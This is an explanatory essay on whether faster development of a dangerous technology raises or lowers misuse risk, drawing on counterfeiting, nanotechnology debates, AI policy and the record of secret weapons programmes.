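# Does developing a dangerous technology faster reduce or increase the risk of misuse?

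## What is a hidden project, and how could the speed of development affect it?

People who study dangerous technologies disagree about how quickly to develop them. Some argue for building such a technology early and in the open, because the longer the world waits, the cheaper and easier it becomes to build in secret. Others answer that fast progress itself makes the technology cheap and leaves less time to prepare. Writers on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products from molecular parts under computer control, made the first argument most explicitly, in the early 2000s. Much of the historical evidence comes from nuclear and biological weapons. The question has become practical for artificial intelligence (AI) because it affects whether governments should pause development or sign treaties to limit it.

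Misuse is deliberate harm that a state, a group or a single person does with a technology. Accidents are a separate problem, as is an AI system that its makers can no longer control. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes misuse from loss of control because societies have long experience with people misusing powerful tools but none with machines more capable than people.

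A hidden project is an effort to develop or use a dangerous technology, which its owners conceal from anyone who would stop it. The project's footprint is the mix of staff, money, buildings, energy and purchases it needs, any of which can reveal it. Controls are the rules, inspections and technical restrictions meant to prevent misuse.

### Counterfeit money as an example

Forging banknotes used to be hard to hide. According to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), 90% of counterfeit notes at the time came from lithographic printing, which required a professional with special equipment and supplies. The printer had to make a great many notes to recover the cost. These print runs were typically large enough for the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, to trace the source and seize the notes.

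Then scanners and inkjet printers became household goods. Digitally made notes rose from less than 1% of the fakes found in the United States in 1995 to 54% in 2005, according to the National Academies' *Is That Real?* (2006). A later National Academies report describes the new "opportunist" forger, who uses equipment found in a college dorm room, learns the method from internet searches and may tell no one. Such a forger leaves investigators very little to find. The Secret Service's domestic seizure rate, roughly the share of fake money that agents caught before it reached the public, fell from 70% in 1995 to 26% by 2000, according to the Boston Fed's *Making Money Keeps Getting Easier*.

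Controls on forging banknotes by computer came later. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a system to deter it. By March 2004 a group of central banks had a system that stops personal computers and imaging tools from copying protected notes, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004).

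The years in between are an example of a hidden-project window, the period in which a hostile actor can afford a hidden project and neither detection nor defence would reliably stop it. The window opens when the project first becomes affordable and closes when detection or defence becomes good enough to stop it or limit its effects. For home-printed money, it opened sometime in the 1990s, but the closing date is harder to place. Ten years after the central banks announced their system, Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) cited Secret Service figures showing that inkjet and laser printers still accounted for nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in fake currency recovered in the US in a year. One woman had soaked $5 bills in degreaser, scrubbed off the ink with a toothbrush and printed $50 and $100 notes on the blank paper.

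Yet counterfeits remained rare. The National Research Council estimated that there were about 5 per million US notes in circulation in 2002, two years before the copying block was ready, and credited redesigned notes, public education and policing. Defences therefore worked overall even as individual forgers became harder to detect. How effective defences need to be depends on the harm. A currency can still function with five counterfeits per million notes, but nobody would accept engineered pathogens getting past defences at a comparable rate.

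### Early development and fast development

Calls for "speed" usually mix two ideas, early development and fast development. Development is early if the first success comes sooner, and fast if little time passes between successive stages, such as from the first working device to a cheap one and then to mass production. A technology could arrive early, in 2030, but take twenty years to mature, or arrive late, in 2045, and mature in three.

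The date of the first success and the speed of the later stages are separate questions, and plenty of people want an early start without a fast transition, or the reverse. The two are often confused because money and talent tend to bring both, and a laboratory that has rushed to the first success has the staff and equipment to rush through what follows. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, treats them separately for artificial general intelligence (AI more capable than people across the board). Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought an early start followed by a slow transition was the safest combination, partly because an early start seemed to make coordination easier. The essay, which OpenAI published as a statement of its plans, favors a slow transition because it gives institutions time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place.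 A company may not be able to choose that combination, since it has some influence over when the first success comes but much less over how quickly rivals build on it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the second kind of speed on its own. In the model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and some side effects become visible only after enough time. Nobody can reverse a step once taken. The developer also cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more than its share if things go well. Under those assumptions, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the developer may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as information comes in. Slower scaling also gives people time to write rules and build defences, a benefit the basic model leaves out. This is a fair case against haste when the regulator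 can see the developer's scale. However, the model has only one developer, and a hidden project would ignore the cap.

### The two arguments

The case for early development is that the tools around a technology keep improving anyway. Microscopes, computers, chemical methods and machine parts get better every year for reasons unrelated to the dangerous application, so the application gets cheaper even if a country refrains from developing it. By the time someone first succeeds, dozens of governments, companies or groups may be able to do the same quietly, while defenders have no experience with the technology. Chris Phoenix, writing on nanotechnology in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, the *FAS Public Interest Report* (2003), expected the cost to fall from billions of dollars to perhaps $100 million in ten years. Stopping the tools as well looks hopeless. *The Returns to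 Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 study of whether faster science is good for humanity, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who held in 1955 that the parts of technology are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would work. On this view, an early project, run openly while few others can afford one, gives the world time to build controls around a technology that already exists.

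The case against speed is that progress in the dangerous technology is the main source of those tools. Toner makes this argument about AI. The cost of building the best system keeps rising, but once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again drops steeply. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner calls the time between the first success and its spread an "adaptation buffer", in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Very fast progress could make the buffer too short, or bring several threats at once. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) makes the same point about science in general. If AI speeds up research, engineering a dangerous pathogen may take less expertise, while rule-makers, who already struggle to keep up with new technology, fall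 further behind.

This second argument needs to show more than that advances arrive more often than institutions can respond to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may delay release until further controls are ready, and that the size of each advance matters as well as its timing. The gap widens only when the demands on safeguards grow faster than the safeguards improve. The argument for early development also has a weakness, because it assumes that an early success would not itself make the technology easier to copy.

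### When a speed-up shortens the window

The window lasts *b* − *a* years, where *a* is the opening date and *b* is the closing date. If *b* comes first, the window never opens. If a speed-up brings the opening forward by *x* years and the closing forward by *y* years, the new length is (*b* − *y*) − (*a* − *x*), which equals the old length minus (*y* − *x*). A speed-up therefore shortens the window only if it brings the closing date forward by more years than the opening date.

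Much of the disagreement is about what determines when a hidden project becomes affordable and when controls arrive. Suppose controls arrive fifteen years after the first public success, because regulators and defenders need a working example to study. Suppose also that general progress in tools will make a hidden project affordable in year 20, whatever the leading developer does. If the first success comes in year 15, controls arrive in year 30, ten years after a hidden project becomes affordable. If the first success comes in year 10, that gap shrinks to five years, so the advocates of early development are right in this case.

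If a hidden project instead becomes affordable five years after the first public success, because that success shows others how to do it, an earlier success moves the window without changing its length. A first success in year 15 gives a window from year 20 to year 30, and one in year 10 gives a window from year 15 to year 25. If development is also faster, so that imitation takes two years instead of five, the second window opens in year 12 and lasts thirteen years. The risk is greater still if controls depend on work that proceeds at its own pace, such as treaty negotiations or the slow rebuilding of public health systems. The window then closes on the same date however early it opens, so each year by which it opens sooner adds a year of exposure. Real technologies mix these cases, and a hidden project becomes affordable through general tools or imitation, whichever is quicker.

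Length is also only part of the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time (the hazard) stays constant while the window is open, the chance of at least one catastrophe before it closes is

1 − exp(−hazard × years).

At a hazard of 2% a year, the risk is about 18% over a ten-year window and about 9.5% over a five-year window, so halving the window nearly halves the risk. If moving faster also triples the yearly hazard to 6%, for instance because rivals are racing and defences are untested, the risk over five years rises to about 26%, more than over the original ten. The total risk depends only on the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years, so halving the window reduces the risk only if the hazard less than doubles.

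These numbers are only illustrative. The adjustment does not always count against faster development. If waiting means the window opens when fifty actors can afford a project instead of five, the later window may well have the higher yearly hazard. The formula also covers only danger that builds up over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes this from danger that comes with a transition itself.

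### Four premises

Which of these cases a technology resembles is a matter of fact, and it turns on four premises that both sides tend to assume.

An affordable hidden project is much less alarming if such projects usually come to light within a year or two. Von Neumann thought that attempts to separate secret science from open science succeed only briefly, "perhaps half a decade". If he was right, it would be hard to hide a hostile programme for longer than that, and equally hard for a responsible developer to keep its methods secret.

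The argument from delay depends on the footprints of hidden projects shrinking even while nobody works on the dangerous application. A project's size strongly affects how easily outsiders can detect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 130 megawatts, enough that analysts might spot it by studying the power grid. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders couldn't identify a small enough site by its power use, and they would have to distinguish a mid-size one from hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses.

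Developing a technology in public can make it easier for a hidden project to follow. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, nanotechnology analysts who favoured a controlled first project, conceded in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003) that a second, independent project would be far easier and far more dangerous than the first. But knowledge can spread without equipment. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a follow-up to the AI Futures Project's proposal for slowing AI by treaty, one participant points out that algorithms spread to covert projects while computing power does not. Public development may therefore be safer for a technology that needs scarce hardware than for one that needs only knowledge.

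When controls arrive depends partly on whether work on them can begin from a forecast or has to wait until the technology exists. If forecasts are enough, the disadvantages of delaying development are much smaller than advocates of early development suppose. The central banks took almost four years to get from authorisation to a working system, even though it was a narrow technical fix that all of them wanted. For nanotechnology, where controls would need cooperation between rival states, the FAS Public Interest Report article allowed more than a decade to design, fund and create an international administration.

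## Why did nanotechnology analysts call for early development?

Phoenix asked for more than a decade of preparation because he expected there to be almost no time to prepare once the technology worked. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), the article with the falling cost figures, he estimated that well under a year would pass between the first "assembler" and a factory turning out useful products. He used "assembler" to mean a self-contained machine that builds copies of itself from simple chemicals. One assembler is nearly useless because it can make only specks. A nanofactory would contain a great many assemblers and join their output into objects large enough to use.

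The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who wrote the first book on the subject in 1986, pictured a nanofactory, a programmable machine that would fit on a desk. Its tiny gears and motors would guide molecules made of common elements such as carbon and nitrogen into place to build whatever a data file specified, much as a 3D printer does. This description comes from *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review of the field by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A nanofactory could also build copies of itself. Phoenix and Treder write in their chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that each copy would need only blueprints, feedstock and roughly 200 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram of product, about what it takes to refine aluminium. If every factory copied itself once a day, one would become a billion in a month, according to Phoenix in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris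 Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). Nobody has built a nanofactory, and scientists disagree about whether anybody can.

Nanofactories looked easy to hide because they would be able to copy themselves. Phoenix and Treder contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which cost so much and take so long to develop that outsiders can usually track a country trying to get them. A "starter" nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum, they wrote, and its owner could use it to build larger ones. A hidden project would therefore have most of its footprint before its first machine worked. The argument about speed came to centre on how large that footprint would be and whether it would shrink over time.

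### Reynolds on bans and secret research

Drexler at first kept quiet about the idea because he feared where it could lead. He soon reasoned that other people could think of it too, and he later found that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier. He concluded that silence would not stop the technology, so he decided to try to steer it. The law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds tells this story in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003) as an early lesson in why abstaining fails.

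Reynolds had first made the case in a study released in November 2002. It recommended modest regulation and open professional conduct to keep the public's trust, according to UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002). He sat on the board of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. The longer 2003 version compares three policies: banning the research, confining it to the military, and regulating civilian work lightly.

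A ban on assemblers alone would leave nearly all the work leading up to them legal, and the last steps would continue in secret. A broader ban would cover precision chip-making and much of biotechnology, and ordinary researchers would have to file large numbers of applications for approval. Inspectors would have little to look for under either ban, because the research needed no enrichment plants, unusual chemicals or unusual organisms. Its main tools in 2003 were computers and two kinds of microscope that can image and move single atoms, and laboratories often built these microscopes themselves. Reynolds thought that a ban which stopped 99.999% of the work would do more harm than no ban, since the few state-backed projects that escaped it would have a monopoly and everyone else would lack countermeasures.

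He also considered keeping the technology inside classified military programmes and thought it somewhat better, because the law-abiding side would at least have something. But secrecy also restrains people who obey the law. Reynolds recounts how a scientist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb wrote to the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1953 to ask for a safe in which to store weapons calculations he had done in his own laboratory. He no longer had a security clearance, so the law forbade him to have produced the calculations or to look at them. Admiral David Jeremiah, whom Reynolds quotes, imagined "five smart guys from Somalia" gaining an irrevocable lead while such rules held back everyone who obeyed them.

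This is a good argument against prohibition, but it has less bearing on speed than it seems to. Reynolds conceded that research would eventually require equipment that gave it away, and held only that a ban would come too late by then. On his account, a project becomes easier to spot as it nears success, so it could still be caught late if somebody is looking and has the authority to act. He also didn't ask anyone to hurry, and a government could follow all of his advice without spending anything to reach the first nanofactory sooner. His model was biotechnology, where scientists raised the alarm about gene-splicing in 1973, paused the most worrying experiments, and had federal guidelines for government-funded work by 1976.

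### From open research to fast research

Phoenix and Treder argued for developing nanotechnology quickly. They founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a volunteer group, in December 2002, and their paper on safe use followed in January 2003. They feared a second, independent project more than the first, so they argued that the owners of the first nanofactory should make restricted versions of it widely available, leaving few people with a reason to build their own. The parts would be inert outside the machine, and design limits would make it harder to produce weapons.

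That summer Phoenix also forecast that the cost would fall to perhaps $100 million in a decade, which many companies and countries could afford. If nanofactories were not already widely available by then, he expected laboratories around the world to develop them, and the technology to be "almost impossible to control". He expected the cost to fall because of new families of structural chemicals, new ways of making very small things, better imaging and cheaper computing for simulating reactions.

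He also thought that somebody was bound to use the tools. Public pressure might keep molecular manufacturing out of consumer goods, but armed forces would use it anyway. He tentatively suggested that the safest course might be a single international programme whose product everyone could have, under tight technical limits. It had to start soon, because a country that already had a well-established programme of its own would be less willing to join a shared one.

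The bargain requires the first project to share the technology as well as restrict it. Governments have tried a similar bargain with nuclear power. Countries that could not get the technology, or had to overpay for it, would have a strong motive to steal it, copy it or break its restrictions, and any independent programme might leave the restrictions out. If the first project kept its factory to itself, it would show rivals that the technology works and give them a reason to want their own.

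The clearest call for speed came three years later, in Cascio's interview with the Center, *Revolution in a Box* (2006). Phoenix and Treder said that molecular manufacturing should be developed "as fast as it can be done safely and responsibly". They wanted speed because they considered the technology risky and thought the only realistic alternative was for someone irresponsible to develop it. By "responsibly" they meant heading off an arms race, preventing a monopoly, sharing the benefits widely, regulating the environmental effects worldwide and protecting people from economic collapse. A programme that waited for all of that might be quite slow.

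The Center thus supplemented the general case for an early start with a plan for using the lead. In its view, whoever develops the technology first can build in restrictions and share it, which removes much of the motive for others to develop their own. A responsible group should therefore develop it while few others can afford to try.

The analysts' chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* is their fullest treatment of the dangers, and it is more hesitant than the interview. It repeats the cost argument but never says outright that anyone should hurry. A programme of $100 million to $1 billion, starting around 2010, might succeed before 2020, and general progress would probably make development fairly easy and cheap well before 2030. As the cost fell, the number of possible investors would rise very quickly. The first success would speed this up, since the cost of further development might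 then "drop sharply".

Two passages in the chapter count against early development. Phoenix and Treder wrote that if molecular manufacturing were delayed until 2040 or 2050, other technologies would already have achieved many of its strengths, and its arrival would matter less. They dismissed such a long delay as implausible, not as undesirable. They also thought that a lead of a few months could be decisive in war, and that a country that knew it was first would be tempted to strike at once. On this view, early success is safe only if the right people have it. The 2003 plan addressed that problem by making the first project international, but a simple race to finish early would not.

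### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the cost of a first success falls from $3 billion to $100 million in ten years, in line with Phoenix's estimate, which means it halves about every two years. If the cost keeps falling at that rate, a hostile group with $10 million to spend can afford a hidden project in year 16.8, assuming nobody has succeeded before then.

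Suppose that the first public success cuts the remaining cost fivefold, because everyone learns that the technology can work and roughly how. That equals nearly five years of ordinary price falls. A success in year 8 cuts the cost from about $200 million to $40 million, and the cost then reaches $10 million in year 12, when the window opens. A success in year 14 cuts the cost from about $26 million to $5 million, and the window opens immediately.

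Whether the early success was a good idea depends on when controls arrive. If they arrive in year 15 regardless, the window for misuse is three years with an early success and one year with a late one. If they arrive four years after the first success, because regulators need a real machine to work on, there is no window with an early success and a four-year window with a late one.

The table also shows two variations. In one, the first success is more instructive, so it cuts the remaining cost twentyfold. In the other, the hostile actor has $100 million, which is closer to the budgets of the companies and mid-sized countries Phoenix had in mind.

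| Budget of hostile actor | Cost cut from first success | First public success | Window opens | Window if controls arrive in year 15 | Window if controls arrive 4 years after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | fivefold | year 8 | year 12 | 3 years | none |
| $10 million | fivefold | year 14 | year 14 | 1 year | 4 years |
| $10 million | twentyfold | year 8 | year 8 | 7 years | 4 years |
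| $10 million | twentyfold | year 14 | year 14 | 1 year | 4 years |
| $100 million | fivefold | year 8 | year 8 | 7 years | 4 years |
| $100 million | fivefold | year 14 | year 10 | 5 years | 8 years |

The early success is worse in every pair if controls have a fixed date, but if controls follow the success, it is better in two pairs and makes no difference in the third. The richer actor is the best case for advocates of early development, because it can afford a hidden project in year 10 without help. If the public success that prompts controls doesn't come until year 14, that actor can work for four years before it.

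The twentyfold cut is a problem for Phoenix and Treder's argument, because an early success then gains nothing even if controls follow it. Their own statements suggest a large cut. They said a second project would be far easier, and a stolen nanofactory with its restrictions removed would cost no more to copy than any other product. Their plan therefore depends on those restrictions holding, because a hidden project becomes affordable as soon as someone breaks them.

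In October 2003 Treder said that an international body to oversee the technology might take as long as twenty years to create, and that it had to exist before the technology did. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology concluded that work on the body should begin immediately. But diplomats can build such a body from a forecast, on their own timetable, so its completion date doesn't depend on when the technology arrives. Developing the technology sooner would then only lengthen the time it exists without oversight. The Center wanted both rapid development and long preparation, but by its own figures the two conflict.

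The Center could have replied that diplomats will not start until they see something working. Events over the next decade partly supported that reply. The Center still had no paid staff in 2006. Drexler himself thought that a major effort on policy research would be premature until more people accepted that the technology was feasible, according to Beckstead's *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (2014). The gene-splicing rules that Reynolds admired came quickly and before any disaster, but scientists were already planning the experiments that worried them. Those rules were also meant to prevent accidents, and a laboratory that is prone to accidents has no particular reason to hide its work.

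Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, describe the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control while it is young, when people know least about what it will do. By the time they know more, institutions and careers depend on it. Probably only some controls can be set up early. Export rules or a monitoring agency could be based on a forecast, but a detector for nanofactories, or a test of whether their built-in limits hold, would need a nanofactory to try it on.

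### What Phoenix changed his mind about

By 2014 Phoenix had given up part of the argument. In his conversation with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, he compared two ways molecular manufacturing might arrive. One was a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The other was a loose public community of hobbyists and academics, whom he called "makers", adding one piece at a time.

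He judged the makers' route safer and said that this reversed his previous position. The reversal was in how he ranked the two routes, and the published notes don't describe his earlier view any further. His nearest published position, from 2003, favoured a concentrated programme, but an international and carefully administered one, and he had not recommended that any country go ahead in secret. In 2014 he also kept his warning about hidden projects. He still thought that a government might finish in as little as ten years with no outward sign, and that nanofactory-built weapons would be much easier to use than to defend against.

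He changed his position because he thought the makers' route had no military component, would be more gradual, and was less likely to give one country a decisive lead. He still wanted an early start but no longer favoured fast development. He thought a well-designed seed project might produce computer-controlled molecular tools on the scale of a thousandth of a millimetre within five years. A nanofactory would need too much money and coordination for the makers to build one for some time, which would give society time to adjust. Altman later favoured a similar combination of an early start and gradual development for AI.

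The new route gives up the main protection in the 2003 plan, because hobbyists who share their designs cannot also keep them inside a sealed, restricted machine. The notes do not discuss this drawback. Phoenix and Treder were already moving in this direction in 2006, when they told Cascio that a thousand groups with access would be dangerous enough, that a million or even a billion might not be much worse, and that open design would at least produce more people working on defences. This argument is odd, because if each group has even a small independent chance of doing something terrible, a million groups are far worse than a thousand unless the extra defenders make up the difference. Phoenix seems to have had doubts as well, since in 2014 he wanted a panel of experts to check whether the technology was too dangerous for the makers' route.

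### Would anyone notice a secret project?

Phoenix worried that a government could develop nanotechnology with little warning, because the physicists and chemists it needed would not necessarily have to be leading ones. People tend to assume they would notice if leading scientists stopped publishing, but few would miss the others. A government could also develop several components in parallel and prepare designs in advance, so that products would be ready as soon as the tools were.

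The neuroscientist and engineer Adam Marblestone, then at MIT, disagreed a week later. He argued in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014) that a project on that scale would leave noticeable gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time. He also thought it would work badly, because early science depends on luck and a central programme tends to cut whatever does not fit its plan. His example was DNA origami, a method of folding DNA strands into chosen shapes. It sped up the whole field, but a secret nanofactory project might never have found it. Open publication, by contrast, lets outsiders follow progress and correct their estimates of the danger.

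Drexler mostly agreed with Marblestone. He told Beckstead that informed observers were unlikely to be surprised, because they would see improvements in measures such as the stiffness of very small structures or the number of moving parts in a machine. A secret project could in principle surprise them, but he called that "implausible in the present climate".

This argument is more convincing for a large project than a small one. Marblestone was responding to the idea of a Manhattan Project, and a multi-billion-dollar programme probably would leave gaps. But the 2003 argument was about what happens once the cost has fallen to $100 million. Spread over ten years, that is $10 million a year, less than 1% of the $1.5 billion that the US government set aside for all kinds of nanotechnology in 2015. Missing shipments and staff on that scale would be hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover at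 a few laboratories. Marblestone's point about inefficiency is more convincing. A small secret team can read everyone else's papers, but it has fewer chances of a lucky discovery and cannot openly ask for help.

The argument for starting while governments are uninterested also has a weakness. Governments were not interested in 2014 largely because few scientists believed that a nanofactory was possible. Phoenix listed general agreement that one could be built as a milestone in its development, and expected many more people to start work after that. If he was right, public progress would end the indifference that Drexler and Marblestone were relying on. A public project can therefore prompt secret ones without leaking any technical detail, because it shows that the goal is achievable.

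### Two later assessments

Open Philanthropy commissioned these conversations because it was deciding whether to fund the field. Its 2015 review, a self-described shallow investigation, drew mainly on interviews with five people. The reviewers remained "highly uncertain" about how desirable faster progress would be. They could not settle whether the technology was feasible. In a 2006 report, the National Academy of Sciences had named no specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a guide to what future machines could do, and the Royal Society had been dismissive. The reviewers also left open whether anyone could speed up some purely defensive technology ahead of the rest, which would be the most direct way to bring a closing date forward.

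Marblestone was one of the few people in these conversations who worried that progress was too slow. He thought useful near-term products in medicine and computing were being neglected, and he considered the catastrophic risks improbable and distant. His argument for moving faster doesn't involve hidden projects.

Umbrello and Baum tried to judge nanotechnology's overall effect on society, sector by sector, without putting numbers on it. They expected large benefits for the environment, because cheap solar panels and machines for removing carbon dioxide might largely solve climate change. They also saw a possible large benefit for nuclear disarmament, if cheap precision weapons replaced nuclear ones. They weighed these benefits against violence by rogue states and terrorists, and the chance that much faster computers would make advanced AI harder to control. They tentatively concluded that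 the technology would be good on balance, but said that no definitive conclusion was possible.

Umbrello and Baum wrote that molecular manufacturing could make a rogue group's arsenal smaller and easier to conceal, but could also give everyone else much better sensors. The resulting benefit for disarmament and the danger from rogue actors might cancel each other out. They leaned towards a net benefit, partly because few groups want to destroy the world and partly because surveillance would improve. The first reason is reassuring only while such groups remain few and unable to afford a weapon, and the original argument was that the cost would fall. The second depends on the sensors being in place before the arsenals are. Even a technology that is good on balance may be better developed later, so their conclusion doesn't settle when it should be developed. Umbrello and Baum also distinguished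 two possible effects of research funding, which might bring the technology sooner or might make it more likely to arrive at all.

### How the forecasts turned out

In 2003 Phoenix had very little doubt that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and thought it could take as little as ten years. He was sure it would become a research priority within a few years. His outer limit of 2033 has not passed, but the rest of his forecast has held up poorly. He estimated that spending aimed at the goal was about $1 million a year in 2014, and no government was known to have a focused programme. Umbrello and Baum wrote in 2018 that the technology did not exist, and as of December 2026 nobody is known to have built a nanofactory.

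The 2008 forecast of success before 2020 is harder to judge because it depended on a large programme starting around 2010, and none is known to have started. The work was expected to be cheap and fairly easy well before 2030, and little time remains for that to happen.

Cost matters most here. Phoenix estimated that $100 million might have paid for an entire successful programme by about 2013. A year later the physicist Richard Jones of the University of Sheffield, who was sceptical of parts of Drexler's scheme, suggested that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. That money would get more researchers started, with no promise of a working factory. The two estimates covered different things, but if Jones was anywhere near right, a finished nanofactory would still have cost far more than Phoenix estimated.

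Drexler and Jones disagreed about why so little had happened, and each explanation undermines a different part of the argument for early development. Drexler blamed disagreement about whether the technology could work and how to develop it, which held back funding and coordination. If he was right, the claim that somebody was bound to build it was wrong, at least for two decades, and even the armed forces, which were not expected to hesitate, seem not to have pursued it. Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. If he was right, better microscopes and computers did not reduce the cost of a nanofactory nearly as fast as Phoenix expected, and a cheap secret project did not become feasible with time.

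Advocates of early development can still argue, perhaps correctly, that the tools have kept improving and that a sudden effort could now go quickly. DNA origami has matured, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on molecules whose movements can be controlled. But nobody has tested the claim by trying. Early development looked urgent in 2003 because of a forecast that the world had about ten years, and that time has passed.

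## How long have secret weapons programmes stayed hidden?

Marblestone and Drexler expected outsiders to notice a large secret project because its scientists and supplies would disappear from public view. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed a similar sign in early 1942, when British and American journals were suddenly carrying far fewer papers on fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. In April he wrote to warn Stalin of the danger, four months before the US Army formally set up the Manhattan Project.

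Soviet intelligence first heard of British and American talk about a bomb in September 1941, before Flerov did, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history. Germany and Japan picked up rumours but never got a spy inside. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from these enemies for three years, but it was never hidden from the Soviet Union, an American ally. The American public learned of it when the US bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

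Outsiders also tend to learn of a programme in stages. They may suspect one for years because of odd purchases or an unexplained accident. They detect it when they can identify a particular site or activity, and prove it when their evidence would convince even a reluctant government. An intelligence service may detect a site and keep quiet to protect its sources, so international inspectors often find out much later.

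### The Manhattan Project's leaks

About 130,000 people helped to build the atomic bomb, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Security officers handled more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks were careless talk. When several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

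In June 1943 the US censorship office asked editors not to mention atomic energy, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. In March 1944 a Cleveland Press columnist back from a holiday in New Mexico wrote about a guarded "mystery city". The column, reprinted in Wellerstein's *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013), named Los Alamos and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and put the population at 5,000 to 6,000. It also passed on reports of tremendous explosions and a rumour that Oppenheimer was working on a beam to stop aircraft engines. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that the man was in his sixties. If Germany or Japan noticed the column, they seem to have done little with it. Wellerstein thinks the secrecy held partly through luck.

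The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not hold against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed on secrets from Los Alamos, and none of them knew about the other two. Most of the Soviet Union's atomic spies volunteered out of political conviction. Yet the project's own history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt investigation had kept any substantial information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). According to an estimate in the Energy Department history, spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The people running a secret project may thus not know that a rival is copying it.

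### Seven cases

The dates and sizes below are approximate, and historians still argue about several of them.

| Programme or site | Began | Outsiders had firm knowledge | Years hidden | Size | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | Soviet Union from the start; Germany and Japan in 1945 | 0; 3 | 130,000 people | Spies; the bombing of Hiroshima |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | 1974 | 1989 | 15 | 30,000 people | A defector |
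| Magnetic enrichment of uranium, Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Several thousand people | A lost war, then a defector and inspectors |
| South Africa's bombs | 1974 | Test site in 1977; finished bombs in 1993 | 3; 19 | A few hundred bomb-makers, six bombs | A Soviet satellite; the president's announcement |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | Room for 50,000 centrifuges | Foreign intelligence and an exile group |
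| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | By 2009 | At most 3 | Room for 3,000 centrifuges | Foreign intelligence |
| Reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | One reactor | Photographs that Israel obtained |

Biopreparat is the most worrying case because it was so large. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and set up Biopreparat about two years later, supposedly to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons programme, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings, but a plant for growing anthrax looks much like one for making vaccines. Suspicions went unconfirmed for ten years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes,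 defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, regularly inspected the sites that Iraq had declared. Part of the secret programme was in buildings next to those sites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Iraq was enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that Western analysts thought nobody would still use. The programme was discovered only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. A defector described the machines, and that June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

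How long a programme stayed hidden also depends on whether one measures the whole programme or a single site. Iran's Natanz site stayed secret for only about two years before an exile group revealed it in August 2002, but Iran had started working on centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, in the mid-1980s. By 2002, it had hidden much of the programme from inspectors for about 17 years.

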